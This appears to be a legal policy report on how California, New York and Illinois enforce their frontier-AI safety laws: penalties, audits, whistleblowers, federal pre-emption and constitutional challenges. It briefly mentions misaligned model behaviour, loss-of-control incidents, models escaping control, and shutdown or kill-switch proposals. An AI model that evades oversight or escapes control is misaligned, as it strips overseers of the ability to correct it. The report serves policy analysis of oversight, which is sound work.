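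Under Senate Bill 53, an incomplete answer to a subpoena isn't a violation. The European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete reply, but Bonta had to either ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or sue with the evidence he had, and he chose to sue.

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons. In April 2027 it releases a model without that test, but its system card mentions "extensive external testing". An engineer reports this to the Attorney General in May. The Attorney General subpoenas the company's contracts with testers, finds none for this model and sues in the autumn. The state would allege two violations, breaking the framework and making a misleading statement, with a maximum total penalty of $2 million. The company might reply that a customer's trial counted as external testing, or that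 the state is penalizing it twice for one mistake. Because the case is civil, the state would only have to show that its version is more likely true than not.

Many civil penalty cases end in a settlement, which can include promises that a judge couldn't order under section 22757.15. A developer might agree to hire an outside monitor in return for a smaller penalty.

Enforcement could take years. According to the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection* (2026) page, the state investigated the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 2023 over a data breach and sued in May 2026. It sued the property company MV Realty in December 2023 and settled in May 2026, two weeks before the trial was due to start. The OpenAI suit came less than four months after the company disclosed the attack, so Bonta can move faster when he treats a matter as urgent. A dispute over a late system card should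 also be simpler than the two older cases, since the company's own website usually shows when it released the model and when it published the card.

MV Realty, a mid-sized company, agreed to pay nearly $1.2 million in civil penalties, plus refunds, to settle a case involving nearly 1,500 homeowners. The maximum penalty for one violation of Senate Bill 53 is similar to those civil penalties.

### What private parties can do

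Only the Attorney General can sue for the $1 million penalty. A customer, competitor or advocacy group that notices that a report is missing can publicise this and send him the evidence, but can't make him act.

Private plaintiffs, as well as the state, may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers practices that break other laws. Section 22757.15 reserves only the "civil penalty described in this section" for the Attorney General. A company would argue that the Legislature wanted one public enforcer and that private lawsuits would defeat that plan. The wording favours private plaintiffs, though the question seems undecided.

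The bigger obstacle is that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, a condition that California voters added in 2004 and that few people would meet because of a late safety report.

- A business customer has the best chance if it paid for a model because the developer falsely claimed to have followed its framework.
- A competitor would have to show that it lost sales because its rival skipped the paperwork, which would be very hard to prove.
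- An advocacy group has a better argument than it might seem. In a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money by responding to a practice that threatens its mission. A watchdog that paid researchers to work out what a missing report should have contained could try the same argument, as long as it didn't spend the money only to prepare a lawsuit.

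A successful private plaintiff could win only a court order and the return of money, not a penalty or damages. But an advocacy group may want an order to publish the report, and section 22757.15 doesn't provide for such an order.

County prosecutors can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Two district attorneys joined Bonta in suing MV Realty, so in theory San Francisco's district attorney could sue over a missing safety report even if the Attorney General chose not to.

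### The cut from $10 million to $1 million

In mid-July 2025, the bill included a civil penalty but did not specify an amount. Lawmakers then added penalties that increased with the severity of the violation, up to $10 million. Amendments dated 5 September replaced these with a single maximum of $1 million. The Legislature passed the bill about a week later, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

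The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". It doesn't attribute the request to any particular company or trade group, and it gives no separate reason for choosing that amount. The list also includes dropping the independent audits planned from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

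Nobody has publicly tied any of the bill's known opponents to the penalty. The committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against the bill and preferred uniform federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom to veto it. A preference for federal rules explains opposition to the whole bill, but not why a penalty should be $1 million rather than $10 million.

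Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it noted that companies could face "monetary penalties" under the bill for breaking their public commitments, and it did not object to the penalties.

Newsom's position probably also mattered. He had vetoed Senate Bill 1047 a year earlier, and a working group he set up afterwards emphasised transparency more than punishment. His veto message did call for "severe consequences for bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with a $1 million maximum, but a bill with mild penalties must have looked easier to get signed.

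The committee called the final penalty "much more lenient" than the one in Senate Bill 1047. That bill's penalties were for models that caused harm or threatened public safety, not for missing documentation. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. Because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first offence would have been at least about $10 million. A fairer comparison is the version of New York's RAISE Act that was awaiting the governor's signature at the time, which allowed up to $10 million for a first breach of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones.

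### Public allegations so far

The clearest public allegation of a breach came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026 it claimed that OpenAI had broken Senate Bill 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

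OpenAI disputed the claim, saying it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The Attorney General hasn't announced any action on the complaint.

The OpenAI case depends on what the company meant by a sentence in its own framework, not on a missing document, and Senate Bill 53 doesn't explain how to settle that. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, and doing the same here would hurt OpenAI. Courts also traditionally resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour, which would help OpenAI but also reward vague frameworks. A judge would therefore have good reason to prefer the contract approach, at least where the company could easily have written the sentence more clearly.

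Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the only one he has brought against a developer over the safety of its frontier models. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests them. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

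Some of these accusations resemble violations of Senate Bill 53. For example, a false claim about strict testing controls could be a misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk. News reports of the public nuisance and unfair competition claims don't mention Senate Bill 53, but the state could still rely on the bill within the unfair competition claim. In the 23andMe case, Bonta combined the Unfair Competition Law with several more specific statutes.

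The older laws have practical advantages. The attack itself probably fell outside most of the new law's definition of a critical safety incident, and the Unfair Competition Law allows a judge to order changes. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants such orders, as well as any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct.

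The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even if both named defendants paid that for each of the 80 known incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one missing system card. The total could be much larger if each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, counted as a violation.

### Changes proposed since the law took effect

On 18 September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. He released the resulting report on 18 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency, the California Government Operations Agency wrote the report, titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra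 Nelson, a former White House science official.

The governor's announcement and the press coverage mention no change to the $1 million maximum or to the Attorney General's exclusive right to sue for it. The recommendations would mostly affect what counts as a violation and how the state learns of one.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. They would also have to report more kinds of incident. Newsom's order had asked for the category to include loss of control, such as the recent hackings. Under these changes, a company that had no duty to report this summer because nobody was hurt would have to report within 48 hours, and a late report would clearly be punishable.

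Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, restoring the protection for contractors that the Legislature removed in 2025. This would help detect violations more than any change in the size of the penalty, because people often feel free to speak only after they have left a company.

The state would also set baseline safety standards, and licensed auditors would test models during training, development and deployment. According to UA.News, the auditors would give regulators their findings without redactions. Companies would have less incentive to write vague frameworks, because they would have to meet the state's standards as well as their own. Regulators would also get evidence that the companies hadn't selected.

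Auditors depend on the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The experts therefore recommend that California consider having officials assign the evaluations. Newsom had already signed two laws that provide some of the groundwork, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

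The proposal that attracted the most attention would let officials order a model shut down immediately. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, so a late document wouldn't be enough. A company could ask a court to suspend the order, but the order would apply in the meantime.

None of these proposals is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them. The proposals could change a great deal before they reach him, as the 2025 law lost its audit requirement, its contractor protections and most of its maximum penalty in the last weeks before it passed.

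## New York's two penalties and the Illinois version

Under section 1427 of New York's General Business Law, the state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that releases a model there in 2027 without a safety report. Under section 1428, a different body can fine the developer $1,000 a day for failing to register with the state, without going to court. Both sections are part of the RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in March 2026.

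James can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, imposes the daily charge. DIGIT must notify the company and hold a hearing before imposing it.

| Failure by a large developer | Attorney general's lawsuit | DIGIT's charge |
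|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete transparency report | Yes | No |
| Missing framework, or a change not published | Yes | No |
| Missing summary of internal-use risk | Yes | No |
| Unreported or late incident report | Yes | No |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes | No |
| Breach of its own framework | Yes | No |
| No current disclosure statement | Arguable | $1,000 a day |
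| False information in the disclosure statement | Arguable | $1,000 a day until corrected |
| Unpaid share of DIGIT's costs | No | The amount owed |

A company registers by filing the disclosure statement, so the daily charge applies to that form but not to the safety documents. DIGIT receives the quarterly risk summaries and the incident reports, but it can't fine a company for failing to send them.

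The "arguable" entries depend on whether the disclosure statement also counts as a document that section 1427 requires a company to "publish or transmit". The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says it does. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the two penalties as "distinct enforcement provisions", which doesn't rule out both applying to the same failure. The text gives good support to Wiley's reading, because DIGIT's charge comes "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act, and the attorney general's penalty is the only obvious one.

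A company could reply that it "files" a disclosure statement and "transmits" other documents, but submitting a form through a website surely transmits it. It could argue more persuasively that legislators wouldn't have added a $1,000 charge for a failure that already carried a penalty of up to $1 million. That argument might at least persuade a judge to keep the penalty small.

The daily charge alone is modest. A company that never registered would owe $365,000 a year and would owe $1 million after about two years and nine months.

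The companies most likely to pay this penalty are probably those that register and then let the form go out of date. They must renew it whenever the information changes materially, and a privately held developer has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. If a funding round gives a new investor 6%, the form is arguably out of date the day the deal closes, and the act allows no extra time to update it. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50% or more.

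### The bar on unregistered developers

Section 1428 also bars a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. California has no such rule. For a leading developer, losing its New York customers would cost far more than any fine in the act. The ban applies even before release, so it would cover a company that trains a model in New York and sells it only elsewhere.

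But the act gives nobody an express power to enforce the bar. Section 1428 lets DIGIT levy the daily charge and collect unpaid fees, but doesn't mention orders to stop operating. A company registers by filing the form and paying, and no official decides whether it may operate, so there is no permission to revoke. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state can act against companies that don't register, but a spokeswoman gave no details of how.

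James may be able to enforce the bar through an older law. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which she used in her civil fraud case against Donald Trump, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly or persistently acts illegally. The RAISE Act leaves existing legal remedies intact, and running a model every day without registration looks like persistent illegality. Still, a judge would be reluctant to cut off a model's users over a missing form and would more likely order the company to file it within a few days.

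The bar is even less effective against late safety documents, because a company that registers properly can keep operating even if it publishes its transparency report three months late.

DIGIT could try to connect the two. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT might ask each company to list its frontier models and link to their safety reports. A missing report would then make the statement incomplete, and the company would arguably have no right to operate. Companies would object that legislators listed what the statement must identify, and that an agency can't turn a contact form into a safety licence. The objection is strong, since New York's legislators put the safety documents in a separate section with a separate penalty.

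For now, the bar is a stronger sanction than the fines only against a company that refuses to register. Few would refuse, because the form takes little work.

The public list of registered developers, which DIGIT must maintain, may be more useful than the bar itself. Customers can check it before signing a contract, and banks and insurers in particular might hesitate to buy from a developer that their own regulator hasn't listed.

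### Who pays for DIGIT

The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of running the RAISE Act among the large developers "in pro rata shares". The act doesn't specify the basis for the shares. Equal shares would be hard on a company with revenue of $600 million, while shares based on revenue would leave the largest technology groups paying nearly the whole cost.

A company that follows the law could pay more in fees than a careless one would in fines. If the work costs $8 million a year and eight registered companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million every year, which is also the maximum penalty for a first missing safety report.

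A company that doesn't pay on time faces a charge "equal to the assessments owed". This most naturally means that DIGIT can collect the debt, in which case paying late costs nothing extra. It could also mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would double the bill. Either way, the company has a reason to pay on time, because the bar applies to a developer that has filed its form but not paid.

### Rules that add punishable documents

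DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule, but it can't raise the $1 million and $3 million maximum penalties. Section 1427 covers any document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a document required by a DIGIT rule arguably qualifies. DIGIT could therefore, without a vote in the Legislature, require a new document that James can sue over.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The department's cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to report certain incidents within 72 hours and to submit a yearly notice on whether they complied. A similar yearly notice from AI developers would help James considerably, because a company that had missed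 a deadline would have to admit it or risk making a false statement.

DIGIT appears to have issued guidance but no regulations by early December 2026. Under the guidance, as the National Law Review describes it, summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days after each calendar quarter. If the first period is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April. Guidance doesn't bind a court, but the act's wording is only "every three months", so a company that met the date in the guidance would have a good defense against any claim that it was late.

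### From DIGIT to the attorney general

If a company breaks its duty to submit a quarterly summary, only DIGIT is likely to notice and only James can punish the company in court, so enforcement depends heavily on how the two offices work together. The act, in the New York State Senate's text, requires DIGIT to "consider" sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, but leaves the decision to DIGIT. DIGIT can weigh the severity of an incident, any continuing danger, and the risk of exposing a company's trade secrets or weakening its security.

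This goes further than California's law, which covers only the incident reports. But a company may write a less candid summary if it knows that the document could reach the person who can sue it.

As in California, no rule requires the office to report a missed deadline. But DIGIT should be able to spot one easily, because it will have a list of registered developers and can check which of them sent a summary each quarter.

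### What makes a violation "subsequent"

The act does not define "subsequent", and the reading of that word can more than double the total penalty in a single lawsuit. Suppose a developer that has never faced a case under the act releases one model on 1 March 2027 and another on 1 June, and publishes no report for either. James sends it a written warning on 15 June. The developer then misses the summary due on 30 July, and in the autumn she sues over all three failures.

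| What "subsequent" means | Maximum for each failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation after the first | $1 million, $3 million, $3 million | $7 million |
| A violation after a warning | $1 million, $1 million, $3 million | $5 million |
| A violation after a court has already imposed a penalty | $1 million each | $3 million |

The top row fits the wording best, since "subsequent" ordinarily means later. Also, under the bottom row, a second violation might not count as "subsequent" and would then have no maximum of its own, because the act sets maximums only for "a first violation" and for subsequent ones.

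The company's best argument is that legislators usually set higher penalties for repeat offenders because the first penalty should have taught them something, and a company that hasn't yet been penalized can't have ignored that lesson. The reading based on a warning fits this purpose well, but nothing in the text supports it. A judge who liked that reading could reach much the same result under the top row by setting a low penalty for the June failure, because the amount depends on severity.

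If a developer released two models without reports on the same morning, neither failure would come after the other, so even on the ordinary meaning of "subsequent" the maximum might be $2 million instead of $4 million.

If a violation counts as subsequent only after a court has imposed a penalty, a company that always settles without admitting anything would never face the higher maximum. James could deal with this by insisting that every settlement count as a first violation. DIGIT could also try to define "subsequent" by rule, but a court might give the definition little weight because DIGIT doesn't enforce that penalty.

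### How $10 million became $1 million

The RAISE Act passed the Legislature in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. New York governors can do this through a chapter amendment, an agreed change that the Legislature passes after the signing. The amendment cut both maximums by 90%, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

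Her public explanation was mostly about the duties. She wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reason to make the duties clearer, but it doesn't explain why the penalties for breaking them should be a tenth as large.

New York's effort to match California better explains why it cut its penalties. Governor Hochul said in her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Morrison Foerster also says the cut brought New York's penalties closer to California's $1 million maximum.

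Industry pressure was probably the other reason. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that technology companies pushed their views aggressively during the negotiations and that Hochul pressed the penalties "substantially downward". They call the resulting stakes "modest". They don't name the companies or connect any to a particular penalty figure.

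The companies didn't get everything they wanted. Berman and Oberfield report strong efforts to extend the deadline for incident reports to as many as 15 days, as in California, but New York kept the 72-hour limit. It also kept a higher maximum penalty for later violations. That $3 million maximum can't have been copied from California. It looks more like a compromise, since it keeps the original bill's one-to-three ratio between the maximums for first and later violations.

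### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies him as Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, and reports that more full-time staff would follow. Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch".

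New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it. Also on 10 November, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test AI systems. The center will also help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which may weaken this plan. Its scientists could notice that a framework skips a required topic, but they would struggle to tell whether a company had done the tests it promised.

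A week later, James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers in late November. Because both offices are so new, James may well start with simple cases, such as a model with no safety report on its developer's website.

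The attorney general will need employees' help with the harder cases. In September, her office issued an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies. The RAISE Act doesn't protect workers who do so, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law does. This general whistleblower law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It covers former employees and independent contractors, whom California's frontier AI law leaves out. A worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to the authorities, which could give a company time to finish a missing document.

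### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its penalties closely resemble New York's. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek them, and the maximums are again $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

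The law begins in two stages, which the National Law Review sets out:

- **From 1 January 2027:** disclosure statements, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework
- **From 1 January 2028:** frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and annual audits

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says developers face overlapping reporting duties in New York and Illinois from the start of 2027, but most of the Illinois duties start a year later. A company that releases a model in June 2027 without a safety report risks penalties in California and New York but not in Illinois. If it falsely claims to have followed its framework, it risks a penalty in all three states.

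Illinois differs from New York mainly in requiring audits. From 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large, a developer must hire an independent auditor with proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act, according to the National Law Review. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the results to the agency and the attorney general. The attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to obtain an audit, as it can for a missing safety report.

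Audits will do little to help detect missing public documents, which anyone can notice, but they should help much more with records that companies keep private. Suppose a system card published on 1 March 2028 describes a completed test for help with biological weapons. The auditor asks for the test records and finds that the test finished on 20 March. The company has made a misleading statement and probably broken its framework. Without the audit, the state would probably have learned of this only from an employee. An auditor could also find an unreported incident in the company's internal logs.

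California and New York require nearly the same framework as Illinois, so a published audit finding that a company ignored its own testing rules would give the attorneys general of both states a reason to investigate. A company that expects a bad audit might prefer to skip it and risk the penalty, but that would make officials in all three states suspicious.

Some failures will get through because "substantial" compliance leaves room for small lapses. A single report published 21 days late, for example, might not change an auditor's conclusion. Audits are also yearly, so a company could miss a deadline in February 2028 and the state might not learn of it until 2029. The 30-day limit starts only when the company receives the report, so the company could gain time by disputing drafts.

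Auditors here also face pressure to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The rule against financial conflicts should exclude a firm that owns shares in the developer, but it probably doesn't exclude one that hopes to be hired again next year.

Two National Law Review articles differ on how much of the report Illinois officials will see. According to one, they receive the full report, while the other refers to a redacted one. If they receive only the redacted version, they will see no more than the public does, and the company will decide what to black out.

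## Legal and political limits on enforcement

California and New York could lose their power to penalise developers even if they don't repeal their laws. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption, and a court can strike down a state law that violates the US Constitution. The European Commission doesn't face these risks, but most of the companies it is likely to fine first are American, and its AI Office is small.

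### The presidential order of December 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
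- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and had to make the states on it ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when consumer protection law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful output.

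An executive order directs the president's administration, so it can't cancel a state law. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) makes the same point and estimates that about $21 billion in broadband money is at stake nationwide.

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems. But he told the Commerce Department to list laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and an opponent could easily describe the California and New York acts that way. Mondaq included both among the laws the department could list. The department was due to publish its list by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

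The FCC's task bears most directly on safety documents, because a federal disclosure standard could replace the state reports. But the agency can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it, which mainly concern communications networks. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union questioned whether the FCC or the FTC has the authority, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). The FTC nevertheless voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's. Even if a court accepted that theory, it would hardly help a developer with a missing safety report, since neither state act requires a model to alter its output.

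Trump's order also tells agencies to examine whether they can make some grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. Venzke doubts that the administration can change grant conditions on its own when Congress created the programme. In California and New York, a governor who signed such an agreement might also be unable to bind the attorney general, who brings the cases and is elected separately.

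### The Colorado lawsuit

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. No court ruled on it. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

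The administration got much of what it wanted without winning in court, although Colorado's legislators had been trying to change the law before anyone sued. Other states whose legislators doubt their own law may well give way if sued. California and New York seem less likely to, since both have recently set up or proposed more oversight.

A federal suit against either act would also need different arguments. The Justice Department attacked Colorado's law on the grounds that it forces models to "produce false results", an objection that doesn't apply to publishing a system card. But the White House has also opposed requirements for safety documents. In a February memo, it called a Utah bill "unfixable" without giving legal reasons. The bill would have required developers of large frontier models to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents.

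No suit against California's Senate Bill 53 or New York's RAISE Act appears to have been filed by early December 2026.

### What Congress could do

Congress can override the state acts but has failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November LawAI reported that Republicans were trying to add a pre-emption clause to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. The White House published a legislative outline in March 2026, but any bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

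In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because of the sweeping freeze.

The two then put the safety duties into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets.

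The bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that its obligations aren't new because they have applied since January 2026, but that reading would be hard to defend, since the clause also forbids states to enforce such laws. "New" could instead mean anything beyond the federal duties, in which case a state might keep the duties that match them.

For a company with a late document, the federal bill would be much harsher than the state laws it replaced.

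| | California and New York | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Maximum for a first report that is 21 days late | $1 million in each state | $21 million |
| Missing transparency report from a smaller frontier developer | No penalty | Apparently up to $1 million a day |
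| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The daily penalty would also settle whether a late report is a violation, since a company would owe money for each day of delay.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give a large developer at least a year after enactment to publish its framework, but the pre-emption clause appears to have no matching delay. California could therefore lose the power to penalise a missing framework months before the federal duty began, which would benefit developers at first.

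State attorneys general would also have to defer to the federal government in some cases. Under the section on outside verification, a court must pause a state's lawsuit while the US attorney general pursues the same violations. An administration that disliked strict enforcement could keep state lawsuits on hold by bringing its own case and moving slowly.

The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition could probably continue. An unfair competition claim that relied on a breach of Senate Bill 53 would be much less likely to survive.

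Trahan has since changed her mind about pre-emption. On 19 November she published an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't signed on to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. The full text isn't public, and the outline doesn't settle whether a state law with faster reporting but weaker penalties counts as "more protective". New York, for example, requires incident reports within 72 hours but has a maximum penalty far below $1 million a day. If the federal deadline were longer, a court would have to decide whether New York's law survives.

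By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the state acts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte spoke in September of a December floor vote on a combined package. Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to end a filibuster or override a veto. Trump wants state laws overridden and most Democrats want the stronger ones kept, so the state acts will most likely stay in force in 2027, though a serious AI incident could quickly change the politics.

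### The argument from free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that a state law requiring it to describe the catastrophic risks of its own product forces it to express the state's concerns.

Courts most readily accept rules that require a company to state plain facts about something it sells. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a much stricter test to other disclosure requirements.

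Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a developer challenge the state's documentation requirements. The court blocked part of a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also blocked a rule that made online businesses assess in writing how their products might harm children, and give the assessment to the state on request. The second rule looks much like a duty to summarise catastrophic-risk assessments.

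California's best reply is that both laws concerned what people read and see online, so the reports pressured companies to restrict lawful speech. Senate Bill 53, by contrast, concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. It lets each company choose its own thresholds, and a company can describe a risk as low if that is what it honestly found.

The outcome of a legal challenge probably depends on the document. A model's release date and languages are plain facts, as is most of an incident report, which the public never sees. The risk summaries and the framework are more open to challenge because they require judgments about a category of danger that legislators defined. Only large developers owe these documents, and they are therefore the ones whose absence the states can most often penalise. The law against misleading statements is safer than any of the document requirements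 because it doesn't force anyone to speak.

New York may have an easier time defending its requirements in court because the appeals court that covers it applied a lenient test in 2001 when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury.

Many developers published system cards before any law required them to. This makes the burden of a legal requirement look small, though a company that is willing to publish can still object to being compelled. Voluntary publication may also explain why nobody has hurried to sue. A constitutional case would cost a good part of the $1 million in penalties it might save, so a company would sue mainly to get rid of the law.

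A company that published three weeks late could make a narrower argument based on due process, which requires a law that imposes penalties to give fair warning of what it punishes. A judge unsure whether the penalty clause covers lateness could rely on this requirement to rule that it does not, and so avoid the larger constitutional question.

### The argument from interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden that trade excessively. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk violating this limit because they impose costs far beyond the state that outweigh the local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Civitas Institute,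 a think tank, adds that bad regulation in California would deprive the rest of the country of innovation.

A 2023 Supreme Court decision on a California pork law is a problem for developers. The law bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. The court let the law stand and rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always unconstitutional if it has effects outside the state.

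Under the remaining balancing test, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Publishing a report online is a light burden compared with rebuilding a barn. A company can also use one report for every state, and the acts treat Californian and out-of-state companies alike.

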